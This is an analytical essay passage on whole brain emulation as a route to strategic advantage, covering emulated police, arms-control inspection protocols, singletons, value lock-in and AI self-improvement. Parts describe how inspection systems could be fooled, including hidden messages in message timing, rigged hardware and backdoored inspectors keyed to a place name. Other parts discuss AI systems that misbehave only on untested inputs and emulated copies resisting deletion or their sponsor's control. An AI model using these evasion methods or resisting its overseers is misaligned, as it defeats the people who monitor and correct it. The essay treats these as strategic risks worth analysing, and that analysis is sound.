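Suppose a parliament commissions a template for its police and tests copies with thousands of staged orders, such as to arrest an opposition leader without a warrant. If the copies always refuse, a president planning a coup can't look for a police chief who will help him, because every district's chief is a copy of the same emulation. A dictator who chose the template could be equally sure that no district would side with protesters. Anyone who controlled the stored templates could replace an emulated police force in days,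 whereas purging a human one takes years. The constitution would therefore have to protect the storage, perhaps by giving the courts, the parliament and the opposition a key each and requiring all three keys to change a template.

By the 2026 estimate, all the world's AI chips could run only enough emulations to watch everyone in one small town this closely. Even at $40 an hour, a thousandth of the estimated cost, watching one resident around the clock would cost about $350,000 a year, more than the average income in any country. A government would more likely have ordinary software screen the recordings and pass on whatever looked suspicious. If copies reviewed one hour in a thousand, the cost would fall to about $350 per resident a year.

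### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) asks whether totalitarian governments are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky in the twentieth century. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he observes that the main ones did not last. Hitler's regime lost a war after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives.

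He suspects the Soviet Union collapsed by luck. In a later post on Econlib (2010), he argues that it fell because Gorbachev's generation of leaders was not ruthless enough to keep power. He thinks Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and carried on ruling.

A regime that wants to last therefore needs successors as committed as its founders. But while freer countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind. What those leaders see abroad weakens their faith. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession", and the great political danger is movement toward world government.

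Emulation could help a regime with both parts of this dilemma. The regime could save copies of its founders at the height of their conviction and run them whenever it needed leaders. It could also let copies of scientists read foreign research, then keep their results and reset the copies before they began to envy foreigners.

Copying would also avoid the weaknesses of dynasties, because copies don't have children. A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* doubts that a family like North Korea's can pass on a founder's talent for brutality, since the children of exceptional parents tend to be less extreme. A contributor to *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* argues more generally that bad marriages and genetic chance almost always disrupt dynastic plans within a few generations.

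However, a dictator is a poor candidate for copying, because each copy of a man who wants to rule alone will want the same thing. A ruler who never aged would not necessarily last much longer either. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) mentions an analysis by Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than death. Many are removed by coups and revolutions, so guards who never change sides might help a dictator more than immortality would.

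### Inspectors from both sides

Shulman's treaty protocol deals with an old problem in arms control. An inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. Shulman considers two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own lineage, and proposes the following arrangement.

1. Each state contributes copies to a joint inspection team.
2. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects the emulations in it from tampering.
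3. All members examine the same feeds from cameras and other sensors.
4. Each member has a separate way to alert the outside world, so no colleague can silence it.
5. Messages are short and public, which leaves little room for codes.
6. The team regularly reverts to its saved states, so nobody takes a secret home.

Each state can then admit the other's inspectors almost anywhere, because what they learn will not help anyone attack it, except to punish a violation.

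Suppose states A and B agree not to use emulations to design systems for tracking each other's missile submarines. A asks to inspect a data centre in B. The inspection team consists of two copies of Mara, a naval engineer from A, and two of Tomas, an engineer from B. They spend a week reading project files and questioning B's emulated staff, and they learn where B's submarines patrol. At noon each day they publish one word, "clear" or "violation".

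On the fifth day, Mara finds a submarine-tracking project filed as whale research. Tomas may deny it, but he can't block her alarm. If she had found nothing, A would have received a seven-word message, and the program would have deleted all four copies along with the patrol routes.

B might suspect that A had trained Mara to raise false alarms as an excuse for war. B could then invite another team, with members from neutral states, to look at the same files.

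Copying would also make inspectors plentiful. Suppose human inspectors can visit a tenth of B's sites each month, and a visit to the site of a violation uncovers it 80% of the time. They would have a 63% chance of finding the violation within a year. Emulated inspectors who visited every site every month would have a 96% chance within two months if the two visits were independent, though they probably wouldn't be, because copies share blind spots.

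Reverted inspectors also couldn't connect small clues from different months. The treaty could allow an archive that only later teams may read, but it would hold every secret the inspectors had seen, and spies would try to steal it.

The protocol also requires both sides to have emulations. During the first owner's lead, the rival has none to send. It would have to trust the first owner's copies, send human inspectors who remember what they see, or obtain the technology from the first owner as part of the deal.

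### Where the protocol could fail

Shulman does not say who would supply the computer that the inspectors run on. If B supplies it, B could secretly copy Mara and question her about A, or build a false data centre to deceive her. If A supplies it, B has to worry that the computer is recording everything Mara sees.

Weapons inspectors have faced this problem before. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that would measure the contents of a nuclear weapon and show only a green or red light. The host had to be sure that the instrument revealed nothing else, and the inspectors had to be sure that the host hadn't rigged it. One partial solution is to order more equipment than the inspection requires, let each side pick some at random to take apart, and keep the rest under joint guard. Checking the hardware this way would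 be much easier if an emulation needed twenty chips than if it needed 20,000.

If the agreed program is open source, both sides can read it, but they can't tell from the code whether the computer is running it. Manufacturers can build chips that compute a short fingerprint of the program they load and sign that fingerprint with a secret key. But a valid signature shows only that the signer had the key. If B made the chips, or extracted a key from one, B could sign the right fingerprint while running a different program.

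The cameras need checking as well. A could give an unpredictable order, such as to shut down a certain row of machines at 2:07 a.m. Its own meter on the power line would then show whether electricity use fell when the inspectors saw the row go dark. A false data centre would fail this test unless B could make the real one respond the same way.

Mara can hide a secret in the timing of even a public one-word message. If she can choose any of 64 minutes to send it, each message can carry six bits of hidden information. Five messages carry 30 bits, enough to pick out one hundred-metre square in a country of ten million square kilometres. Sending every message at exactly noon would prevent this. An alarm has to be able to sound at any moment, so its timing will always leak a little information, though not much if it can sound only once.

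The most serious failure might happen before the inspection. An agent of B in A's laboratory could train Mara to ignore any project that mentions a particular place name, which testers might never think to try. Every copy made afterward would ignore such projects too. Finnveden and colleagues discuss a similar weakness in AI systems, which could behave badly only on inputs that their testers can't produce. They suggest supervising the systems closely in unfamiliar situations and inspecting their internal workings directly, but owners of early emulations might not understand them well enough to inspect them this way. A could instead send inspectors copied from several people and trained in separate laboratories, though it would then have to test each of them for loyalty.

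### Automated watchers

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose using software for a similar job. They are concerned partly with weapons made by advanced nanotechnology, which small laboratories might develop without any activity visible from a satellite.

They reject ordinary state surveillance because it tends to lead to abuse. Letting citizens watch the government in return could limit the abuse but would destroy privacy. They prefer a decentralised network of automated agents that keep what they observe confined and reveal it to humans only when something crosses a tripwire that everyone agreed on in advance. An early example was ThinThread, which William Binney started at the US National Security Agency. It encrypted data on individuals, and analysts could read it only if a judge found probable cause to connect the person with serious crime. The programme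 ended shortly before the attacks of September 2001, and its eventual replacement lacked these protections, which suggests that technical limits on surveillance last only as long as the people in charge choose to keep them.

In the full proposal, the watchers would also monitor each other and take immediate physical action against any that malfunction. Developers would design the system openly, and all parties would switch it on at the same time, so that no party could use it against the others first.

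Both sides can examine the rules an automated monitor follows, whereas nobody may be able to read an emulation's loyalties from its file. But the parties have to agree on those rules beforehand, and a fixed rule might miss a weapons project disguised as civilian research. Emulated inspectors could use judgement in cases the negotiators did not foresee.

Both schemes require very secure computers, since a state that broke into either system could turn it into a spy network inside its rivals. Peterson and colleagues explicitly make this security a condition. They think engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that a multi-trillion-dollar software industry is built on insecure foundations and is very hard to change.

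They also want to avoid centralised solutions, yet they say their network would hold an effective monopoly of force. That would bring it close to Bostrom's singleton, which can include a self-enforcing set of rules.

### A singleton by agreement

Shulman thinks states could scale up his protocol until it joined many superorganisms into one global singleton. Two states might begin by banning one kind of weapon, then limit how many copies each may run and how far each may alter them. Other states might join for the same protection, or because the members threaten them. Eventually the joint force would be stronger than any one member, and none could leave.

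If states created a singleton by agreement, none would have to survive a nuclear war or occupy its rivals, as a conqueror might. Members would keep a share of power, and the terms would probably reflect their bargaining strength when they signed. A state with a temporary lead could therefore secure permanent terms in its favour, perhaps by offering its emulation technology to states that accepted them. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI, in which rivals jointly design systems to pursue a compromise between their goals and give those systems the military power to enforce it.

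Shulman expects emulations to want a singleton because the alternative is unlimited competition. Suppose one group alters its brain model in a way that lets it grow 5% more than its rivals in each doubling period, at some risk to its sanity. After 100 periods, just over eight years if the economy doubles monthly, it will have grown 131 times as much as a group that refused. A group that refused would dwindle until it couldn't afford its computers, so every group has to take the risk. Over time, this could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would consider worthless. If the competition spread into space, colonists might use nearly everything they found to colonise faster, leaving little for lives worth living. Shulman notes that emulations would have to reach an agreement before they dispersed that far.

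Competition might also change their values before they reached an agreement. He therefore recommends shaping the character of early emulations through careful selection, testing and upbringing. This would give the first owner great influence even if it never dominated anyone. But a group that expects to win the competition has less reason than the others to accept limits on competition.

Caplan considers world government more dangerous than many of the threats it is supposed to prevent. In a chapter extract on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government couldn't move away from it. An emulation would have even less chance of escape, because it would need a computer to run on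 and the singleton's inspectors would be monitoring them.

### Preserving values for millions of years

*What is lock-in?* cites the physicist Jess Riedel's definition, under which an AI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that human-level AI would make lock-in possible for a wide range of values. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution to pursue certain goals and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

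The idea is to store minds as well as written rules. An institution could then ask a stored mind how a constitution's authors would have applied it to a technology they never heard of, which the text alone can't show. For each hard case, the institution could start fresh copies of the original judge, tell them the facts in different orders, and see whether they agreed. Keeping many backups far apart and automatically correcting copying errors would preserve the judge almost perfectly.

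Majority voting can remove random mistakes. If seven judges each have an independent 5% chance of error, a majority will be wrong about once in 5,000 cases. But seven copies of one judge share her prejudices, which voting will not correct.

Learning is a bigger problem, because officials must learn in order to govern, and what they learn may change their goals. The paper suggests having copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. A very cautious institution could forbid philosophical enquiry or even stop technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that institutions can prevent this drift than that they can preserve information. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens.

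They expect newly designed AI to suit the purpose better than emulations, which would have human selfishness and changeable values. It would also be cheaper. They calculate that in 2022, chips that could perform roughly as many operations as a human brain could be rented for about $10 an hour. The 2026 estimate for an emulation is 4,000 times as much. They acknowledge that resetting human minds this often would raise severe ethical problems.

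In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century. He describes his treatment of it as hand-wavy and mentions criticism from Overcoming Bias. *AGI and Lock-in* provides much of the missing detail, but its strongest claims are about an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It supports lock-in, the last step in the argument for a decisive advantage, but doesn't show that a first owner would achieve that dominance. The institution also need not be a tyranny, since it could protect voting itself and let voters change everything else.

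### Would the sponsor stay in charge?

A government that handed its army and police to copies might lose control of them. Shulman's *“Evicting” Brain Emulations* (2008) raises this problem for owners in a competitive economy. In its example, millions of copies of a programmer, Alice, work in one of Google's server farms. A new programming language replaces the one they know, and copies of another programmer, Bob, offer to do the new work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their computers, and Google is about to end them all.

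Shulman doubts that these emulations would accept this quietly. They could use politics or violence, and they could find allies among the many other emulations who expected the same fate. In a fight, numbers, ability and access to weapons often matter more than legal ownership. He concludes that owners will probably lose their property unless they can reliably make copies obey, either by force or by controlling what the copies want. He argues that owners who can do that could also use the copies to create a singleton by force.

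Hanson had already argued that profit-seeking projects would scan people who stayed sane as emulations and could earn high wages, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". His reasons were that twins fight, ideologues split into factions, and learning how to change human nature would take time. He allowed that one could imagine how an economically powerful Stalin would run such a project, and suggested that everyone agree to prevent it.

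This is a good answer for firms, but the first owner may well be a government, and a government that wanted power would choose different people. Shulman's argument also has a gap, because a copy might accept deletion under a contract but refuse to attack another country. Many people likewise accept bankruptcy or eviction under laws they consider fair but would refuse to help overthrow a government. An economy of emulations could therefore be orderly even if its members were useless for conquest, though an owner who wanted conquest could look for volunteers willing to accept both deletion and orders to attack.

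The sponsor can control the copies most directly by turning off their power, but only while people it trusts guard the switch. A government that used copies as guards would lose this control. The problem is worse if the copies think faster than humans. At five times human speed, they would have the equivalent of five weeks to plan between weekly cabinet meetings. The sponsor could use several unrelated lineages of copies and have them watch one another, but they might fight each other or combine against it.

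Much also depends on what the copies are loyal to. If they are loyal to a particular ruler, his death would raise the problem of succession. He could have himself emulated, but the copies would then have to decide whether the emulation was still the man they served. If they are loyal to his office, anyone who seized it would also control the copies. Copies loyal to a constitution might refuse an unlawful order from their sponsor, but they would themselves decide which orders were unlawful.

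## Would emulated researchers go on to build superintelligent AI?

A sponsor that kept control of its copies could still lose its position if those copies, or a rival's, built something more capable than themselves. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that emulation is not a stable stopping point. If human researchers can design artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can), they could do it faster as emulations. The AGI could then work on its own design and become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost all mental work. On this view, a world with emulations eventually either develops advanced AI or somehow halts AI research permanently.

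The argument also depends on someone wanting to build the AI. In the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, one participant asked what a group that already dominated emulation would gain by hurrying. It could take time to think and perhaps build only an AI it had good reason to trust. Another answered that the group would have no strong reason to hurry except "natural stupidity". A group with close rivals has a better reason, because one of them might build the AI first. The instability therefore comes largely from competition, and a group with a lead has time to be careful.

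### Four thousand years of safety work

Salamon took her lead time from the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. If the leader's emulations ran a thousand times as fast as people, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses a six-month lead and a speed 100,000 times human, which gives 50,000 subjective years. The 2026 estimate of running costs suggests a limit of about five times human speed, which would reduce these figures to about 20 years for Salamon's lead and two and a half for Bostrom's.

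| Speed | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 50 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 500 years | 4,000 years |
| 100,000 | 50,000 years | 400,000 years |

Twenty years is still long enough for a lot of research, but the leader could run only a few emulations. With 1% of the world's AI chips, it could run 20, which would do a total of 400 years of work in four calendar years. A hundred human researchers could do the same amount of work in that time, without any need for brain scanning.

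Faster thinking also doesn't speed up computers or experiments. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a three-month training run would seem to take 250 years. Suppose that safety research alternates between four weeks of thinking and four weeks of running experiments on computers. Human researchers would get through 26 rounds in four years. At five times human speed, the thinking would take less than six days, and the researchers would get through 43 rounds. At a thousand times, the thinking would take 40 minutes, but they would get through only 52 rounds. The four years would seem to them like 4,000, and they would spend most of that time waiting for results or thinking about earlier ones.

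Salamon counts this slowness as a safety gain. She cites Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as computers improve. Emulations would speed up along with computers, so they would not perceive computers as getting faster and could keep better track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. Salamon's abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* adds that fast emulations would have far more thinking available per unit of computing power, so they would tend to work out in theory how an AI should function instead of relying on brute force.

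This reasoning depends on emulations being cheap. At the 2026 estimate, an hour of emulated thinking costs $8,000 even at five times human speed, and the same money would rent 4,000 H100s for an hour. A researcher with that budget would have good reason to think less and run more experiments. Computers would also seem slower only to the emulations, so a rival with ordinary staff could keep using brute force while the careful group was thinking.

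### One dangerous transition or two

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the risks of reaching AI with and without emulation first. If emulation comes first, the world has to survive two dangerous transitions, first to emulation and then to AI, because AI would still be possible and would eventually be the more powerful technology. If AI comes first, there is only one, because mature AI would make emulation obsolete except as a way to preserve particular people.

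Bostrom thinks emulations would make the later transition to AI somewhat safer. The world would already contain large numbers of fast minds, so AI would be a smaller change, and the leader would have extra subjective time to prepare. If the leader used its lead to form a singleton, its researchers could take as long as they liked.

The total risk of the path that begins with emulation is

r₁ + (1 − r₁) × r₂

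where r₁ is the chance that the arrival of emulation ends in catastrophe, and r₂ is the chance that AI does so afterwards. Suppose that having emulations halves the risk from AI. The table shows how dangerous emulation could be before it would be safer to go straight to AI.

| Risk if AI comes first | Risk from AI after emulation | Highest worthwhile risk from emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
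| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 60% | 30% | 43% |

This fits Bostrom's conclusion that developing brain emulation before AI is attractive only to someone who is quite pessimistic about people's ability to manage the arrival of AI. Someone who puts the risk of failure at 10% would have to think emulation very safe to prefer that order.

Supporters of emulation often say it would be safer because emulations would have human motives. Bostrom is only partly reassured, because people can be selfish and cruel, and it is hard to predict how anyone would behave after becoming much more intelligent and getting a chance to dominate the world. Some also hope that emulation would change the world more gradually than AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to the chapter, casts doubt on this, citing an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation.

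### Should anyone try to make emulation come first?

Even someone who wanted emulation to come first might not be able to make it happen. Bostrom worries that research toward emulation would lead to brain-like AI instead. The research would produce huge amounts of data on the brain and better models of its networks, which engineers could use to build AI long before anyone had emulated a person. He thinks brain-like AI could be especially unsafe, because engineers can copy a feature of the brain without understanding how it works. In a 2017 paper comparing the three routes, the physicist Daniel Eth notes that such AI would be messier than AI designed from the ground up.

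Salamon saw the same difficulty. Emulation needs better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, which would also speed up brain-like AI. She thought emulation would probably improve the chances of a good outcome, but she was least certain whether anyone could make it come first.

Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. A poll at a January 2011 conference asked what kind of human-level machine would come first. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports answers from 35 people, of whom 8 expected it to be very biologically inspired, 12 expected AI inspired by the brain, and 12 expected de novo AI. More than half expected a machine that drew on biology, though not necessarily a copy of anyone's brain.

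Later in 2011, the Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop that considered whether to promote emulation. The group's best guess, according to its report (quoted in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*), was that humanity should not accelerate the technology. The deciding reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare, which the group thought would make a good outcome less likely. In the report, the group acknowledged many shortcomings in how it had collected its members' judgements.

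The same report put the chance of a "win" at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first. By Bostrom's reasoning, people that pessimistic about AI should find emulation attractive, but the group advised against speeding it up. Its members may have doubted that emulation would be much safer, or that pushing for emulation would produce it.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that a group that insists on safety would have a better chance in a race to emulation than in a race to AI. Safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, so the group would need far greater resources to build AI first, whereas it would need only a slight lead to reach emulation first. Someone replied that emulation would also give more research time to everyone building unsafe AI, so the careful group would benefit only if it controlled most of the emulations. This seems right, so the safety case for emulation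 is partly a case for one particular owner having a large lead.

### How much would partial emulations speed up AI?

Some opponents of emulation research expect partial emulations to leak to AI companies, so they think that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad for the world.

They also expect researchers to fill the remaining gaps with machine learning. A program made this way might behave just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge, because training had found learning rules that worked but weren't the ones people have. The program would be capable but not reliably human, and AI companies would also learn from it how to train a partial emulation into something more powerful.

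The 2026 analysis that priced an emulation at $40,000 an hour gives much less cause for worry. It estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. Neuroscience strongly influenced only two of the 20 major deep learning advances the analysis lists, the neural network itself and a type of network widely used for images. It weakly influenced five more and had no influence on the other 13. The analysis therefore puts neuroscience's current contribution to AI progress at about 3%. The extra $100 million is about 7% of a year's worldwide spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.21% of a year, or 0.8 days, with a plausible range of 0.2 to four days.

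The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The estimate assumes that neuroscience will keep contributing to AI at roughly its past rate, and it applies to a fairly small sum. The opponents worry about a project that comes close to succeeding, which would have spent billions and learned how the brain learns. They think neuroscience has contributed little to AI because neuroscientists have not yet made much progress. The start-up Flourish, which is trying to design AI on principles from the brain, should provide better evidence than the past record.

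If the opponents are right, being ahead in emulation could be dangerous for the leader. After decades of expensive research, it might be a year or two from a working emulation when an AI company used the leader's published results to overtake it.

### Making the emulations smarter

Emulated researchers might try to improve themselves instead of building a separate AI. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that a programmer can hardly change one part without affecting others. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, and the owner of an emulation could do the same.

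A change that raises an emulation's intelligence could also change its character. Drugs already alter people's memory and emotions, and this would be a much bigger intervention. Salamon warned that once anyone starts editing, "the brains can become inhuman fast".

At Carboncopies' 2019 workshop, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn raised the possibility of an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that are not quite human. Giving up part of their humanity might give emulations an advantage, which would put competing owners under pressure to allow it. Another speaker, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and thought engineered AI would be better.

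Bostrom suggests that the owner try each enhancement on a few copies while a panel of unenhanced copies studies the effects, and extend it to the rest only if the panel is satisfied. This could greatly reduce the risk of corrupting the copies' motives. If each enhancement has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 20 does is 33%. If the panel catches nine out of ten corrupting changes, the chance that at least one gets past it is 4%.

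However, the panel would be judging minds cleverer than its members, and those minds might know what the panel wanted to see. Some changes in character could also take years to appear. At five times human speed, watching an enhanced copy for ten subjective years would take two calendar years, which is too long for an owner with a one-year lead. Bostrom adds that ethical limits on experimenting with digital people could slow responsible groups and let less scrupulous ones take the lead.

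### How much AI research does AI already do?

Salamon and Shulman imagined emulated people designing AI because, at the time, people did all of that work. AI now does part of it. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing 80% of its code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's main constraint had become the time people needed to review it.

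Anthropic described this as an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that once one part of a process gets faster, a slower part limits the whole. The 80% figure is self-reported, and it does not measure how much sooner the next model will arrive, because the tasks that are easy to hand over may not be the ones slowing progress.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or computers. In their basic model, better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. Progress accelerates by itself if making algorithms 1% more efficient increases the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, counting both effects.

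For example, suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by 0.6% directly and by another 0.3% through more capable AI. The total is 0.9%, so the percentage growth rate gradually falls. If AI became more useful in research and the contribution from AI rose to 0.5%, the total would be 1.1% and the percentage growth rate would rise.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. They find that for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers puts the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents came out. But that figure has been rising, the uncertainty is large, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

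Outsiders might not notice when AI research began to amplify itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that this can happen before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without amplifying itself. Several organisations that share improvements can also reach this point together when none of them would alone.

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, emulated researchers would count as extra labour, which speeds up progress but does not by itself make the acceleration self-sustaining. If AI research runs short of human judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, copies of an outstanding researcher could provide it. But if it runs short of computers for experiments, emulations would make the shortage worse, since each would take up about 20,000 chips.

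### If AI builds the emulation

At the current pace, AI may be able to do the work of AI researchers well before anyone can emulate a researcher. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, whereas the 2026 analysis predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Salamon also considered a scenario in which a partly controlled AGI comes first and helps to build emulations, which then help to design a more sophisticated AI.

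The 2026 analysis estimates that even a superintelligent AI would need at least six months, and more realistically over a year, to produce the first human emulation, because much of the work is physical and has to be done in sequence.

The AI would first work out how neurons change as they learn. Measuring a cultured neuron destroys it, so each measurement shows only one moment. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million. If the rules governing these changes turned out to depend heavily on context, the AI might need a hundred million measurements, costing $5–10 billion. It could instead simulate the molecules inside a synapse, which destroys nothing. A simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but better algorithms might greatly reduce that cost.

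Testing the whole method on a mouse would probably take several more months, after which the AI could scan a person. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, however many machines are available. Finishing the scan in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes, or about 64,000 to finish in three months.

The six-month figure assumes that the simulations mostly work, that everything succeeds the first time, and that someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. A careful project might also test monkeys before a person, and it would need months to learn whether an emulation that seemed normal in its first week stayed normal.

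The first owner of emulation would then probably be whoever controlled the AI that built it. By the time the emulation worked, that AI would have had another year to improve, and it could probably do most research better and more cheaply than any emulated person. The owner would want emulations only for jobs that needed a human mind, such as supervising the AI on behalf of people who did not trust it.

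To help supervise AI, emulations would have to arrive before it became too capable to supervise, so governments might have to halt AI development for a year or more to wait for them. If the halt had a one in twelve chance of collapsing each month, it would last a full year only about 35% of the time. The 2026 analysis estimates about a 1% chance that emulations would be useful in this way and that the world would also agree to a halt, though this is little more than a guess.

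## Is being first with emulation worth more than being first with AI?

If capable AI arrives before emulation, as now seems likely, the first owner of emulation will compete with other people's AI as well as with later emulations. The table compares the first owner of emulation with the first owner of AI. It uses the 2026 estimates for emulation and takes current language models as the example of AI.

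| | First with emulation | First with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likely order of arrival | Late 2040s on Schons's optimistic dates | Probably earlier |
| Suddenness | Years of visible preparation, then perhaps a sudden finish | Gradual so far, but could speed up sharply |
| Cost per hour of work | $8,000 to $40,000 | About $16 to $32 to run one copy of a model |
| Speed | Up to about five times human | Much faster than people at reading and writing |
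| Room for improvement | Easy savings at first, then a tangled brain to redesign | Large, because engineers can change any part |
| Ease of theft | Petabytes of data, and thousands of chips to run it | Terabytes of data, and a few chips to run it |
| Ease of imitation | A rival needs a scan and working neuron models | Rivals already have similar models, chips and staff |
| Confidence in loyalty | A familiar kind of mind, if the copy is faithful | An unfamiliar mind, but easier to inspect and retrain |

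Emulation is harder to steal and imitate than AI, so its owner could probably keep a lead for longer. But the value of that lead depends on cost and on which technology arrives first, and AI is much cheaper and much further along.

Years ago, AI researchers doubted that emulation would be the main route to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. In the survey, 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence included emulation, but none of the hundred most-cited AI authors did.

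The order matters because an owner can charge only as much for an emulated engineer as customers would pay for the best alternative. That would be a human engineer if emulation came first, but it may be a much cheaper AI system if AI comes first.

### What the same chips could do

The 2026 LessWrong analysis compares emulation with AI by counting the chips each needs. One emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, while one copy of a current frontier model needs 8 to 16, so the same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. If the leading models of 2028 to 2030 need a hundred chips each, they could run only about 200.

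The difference is even larger for a single piece of writing. An AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. If an emulated official spent three hours on it at human speed, the chips would cost $120,000. At five times human speed, she would finish in 36 minutes and the chips would cost $24,000.

This comparison leaves out how much useful work each instance does. A model may write the memo in a minute and still need someone to check it, and on a long project the checking can cost more than the writing. An emulation that could form memories would also learn its job, whereas most current models rely on notes because their weights stay fixed while they work. The comparison also leaves out the cost of making each kind of worker, which is billions of dollars for a scan and can be very large for an AI model too.

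The comparison also leaves out that one AI instance can handle many requests at once, so 1,250 instances could be working for far more than 1,250 people. This omission makes AI look worse than it is.

A simple formula shows how good the AI would have to be. Suppose that an emulation uses *n* chips and thinks at *s* times human speed, and that an instance of an AI model uses *m* chips. The AI is cheaper if each instance does more work than

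*m* × *s* / *n*

skilled employees. The table gives this threshold for emulations running at five times human speed.

| Chips per emulation | AI model on 8 chips | AI model on 16 chips | AI model on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.002 employees | 0.004 employees | 0.025 employees |
| 200 | 0.2 employees | 0.4 employees | 2.5 employees |
| 20 | 2 employees | 4 employees | 25 employees |

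At the 2026 estimate, an emulation would cost more than even a very weak AI for the same amount of work. A model running on 16 chips would have to do less than half a percent of a skilled employee's work before an emulation became cheaper. If AI couldn't do a job at all, a person could still do it for less than an emulation. The LessWrong analysis puts a senior professional's time at about $200 an hour, which makes an emulation 40 to 200 times as expensive.

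The result is much less clear in the bottom row. An emulation on 20 chips would cost only $8 per subjective hour, and a model on 16 chips would have to do the work of four employees to match it. If the model can do the job well, that may not be a high standard, since it writes many times faster than a person and handles many requests at once. But cheap emulations could be the better choice for work where AI makes expensive mistakes.

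The bottom row also compares a future emulation with a current AI model. Better chips would help both about equally, but developers would have had decades to make AI more efficient by the time anyone compressed an emulation a thousandfold.

### Which would take off faster?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort going into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. A "takeoff" is the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a fast one gives rivals less time to respond.

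He expects emulation to give more warning than AI. Researchers would probably work their way up from a worm to a honeybee, a mouse, a monkey and finally a person. After the first step, each animal would mostly require more scanning and computing, so researchers could make a decent guess at how much work remained once they had emulated an insect brain, and a much better guess once they had emulated a mouse brain.

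AI has no such series of steps. Bostrom thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that someone would soon find the right idea and write a self-improving AI on an ordinary computer. Commenters in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* likened the difference between AI and emulation to that between a theorist, who can start writing up a brilliant idea tomorrow, and an experimentalist, who must first apply for money to buy equipment.

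AI development has been more visible than Bostrom's contrast suggests. Companies have built their best models in enormous data centres and released a long series of gradually better ones. The contrast might still hold for the last stage, if a company finds a much better method and uses it privately.

Bostrom expects improvement to be easy just after the first emulation works. Programmers could remove unnecessary detail from the model, the owner could scan people with other skills, and managers could learn to organise workers who can be copied and reset. Progress would then slow as the owner used up these opportunities. Emulations or their human supporters might also campaign for a minimum wage or limits on copying, although competition could push governments to drop such rules.

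He gives two possible reasons for a slower takeoff from emulation than from AI. Emulation uses computers less efficiently, so its first owner would probably have less spare computing power to exploit. An AI might also combine all its computing power into one much more capable mind, while emulations would surpass people only in speed and numbers. He is tentative about this, and adds that a slower takeoff would make it more likely that several powers end up sharing control. By his reasoning, being first with AI offers a better chance of a decisive strategic advantage than being first with emulation.

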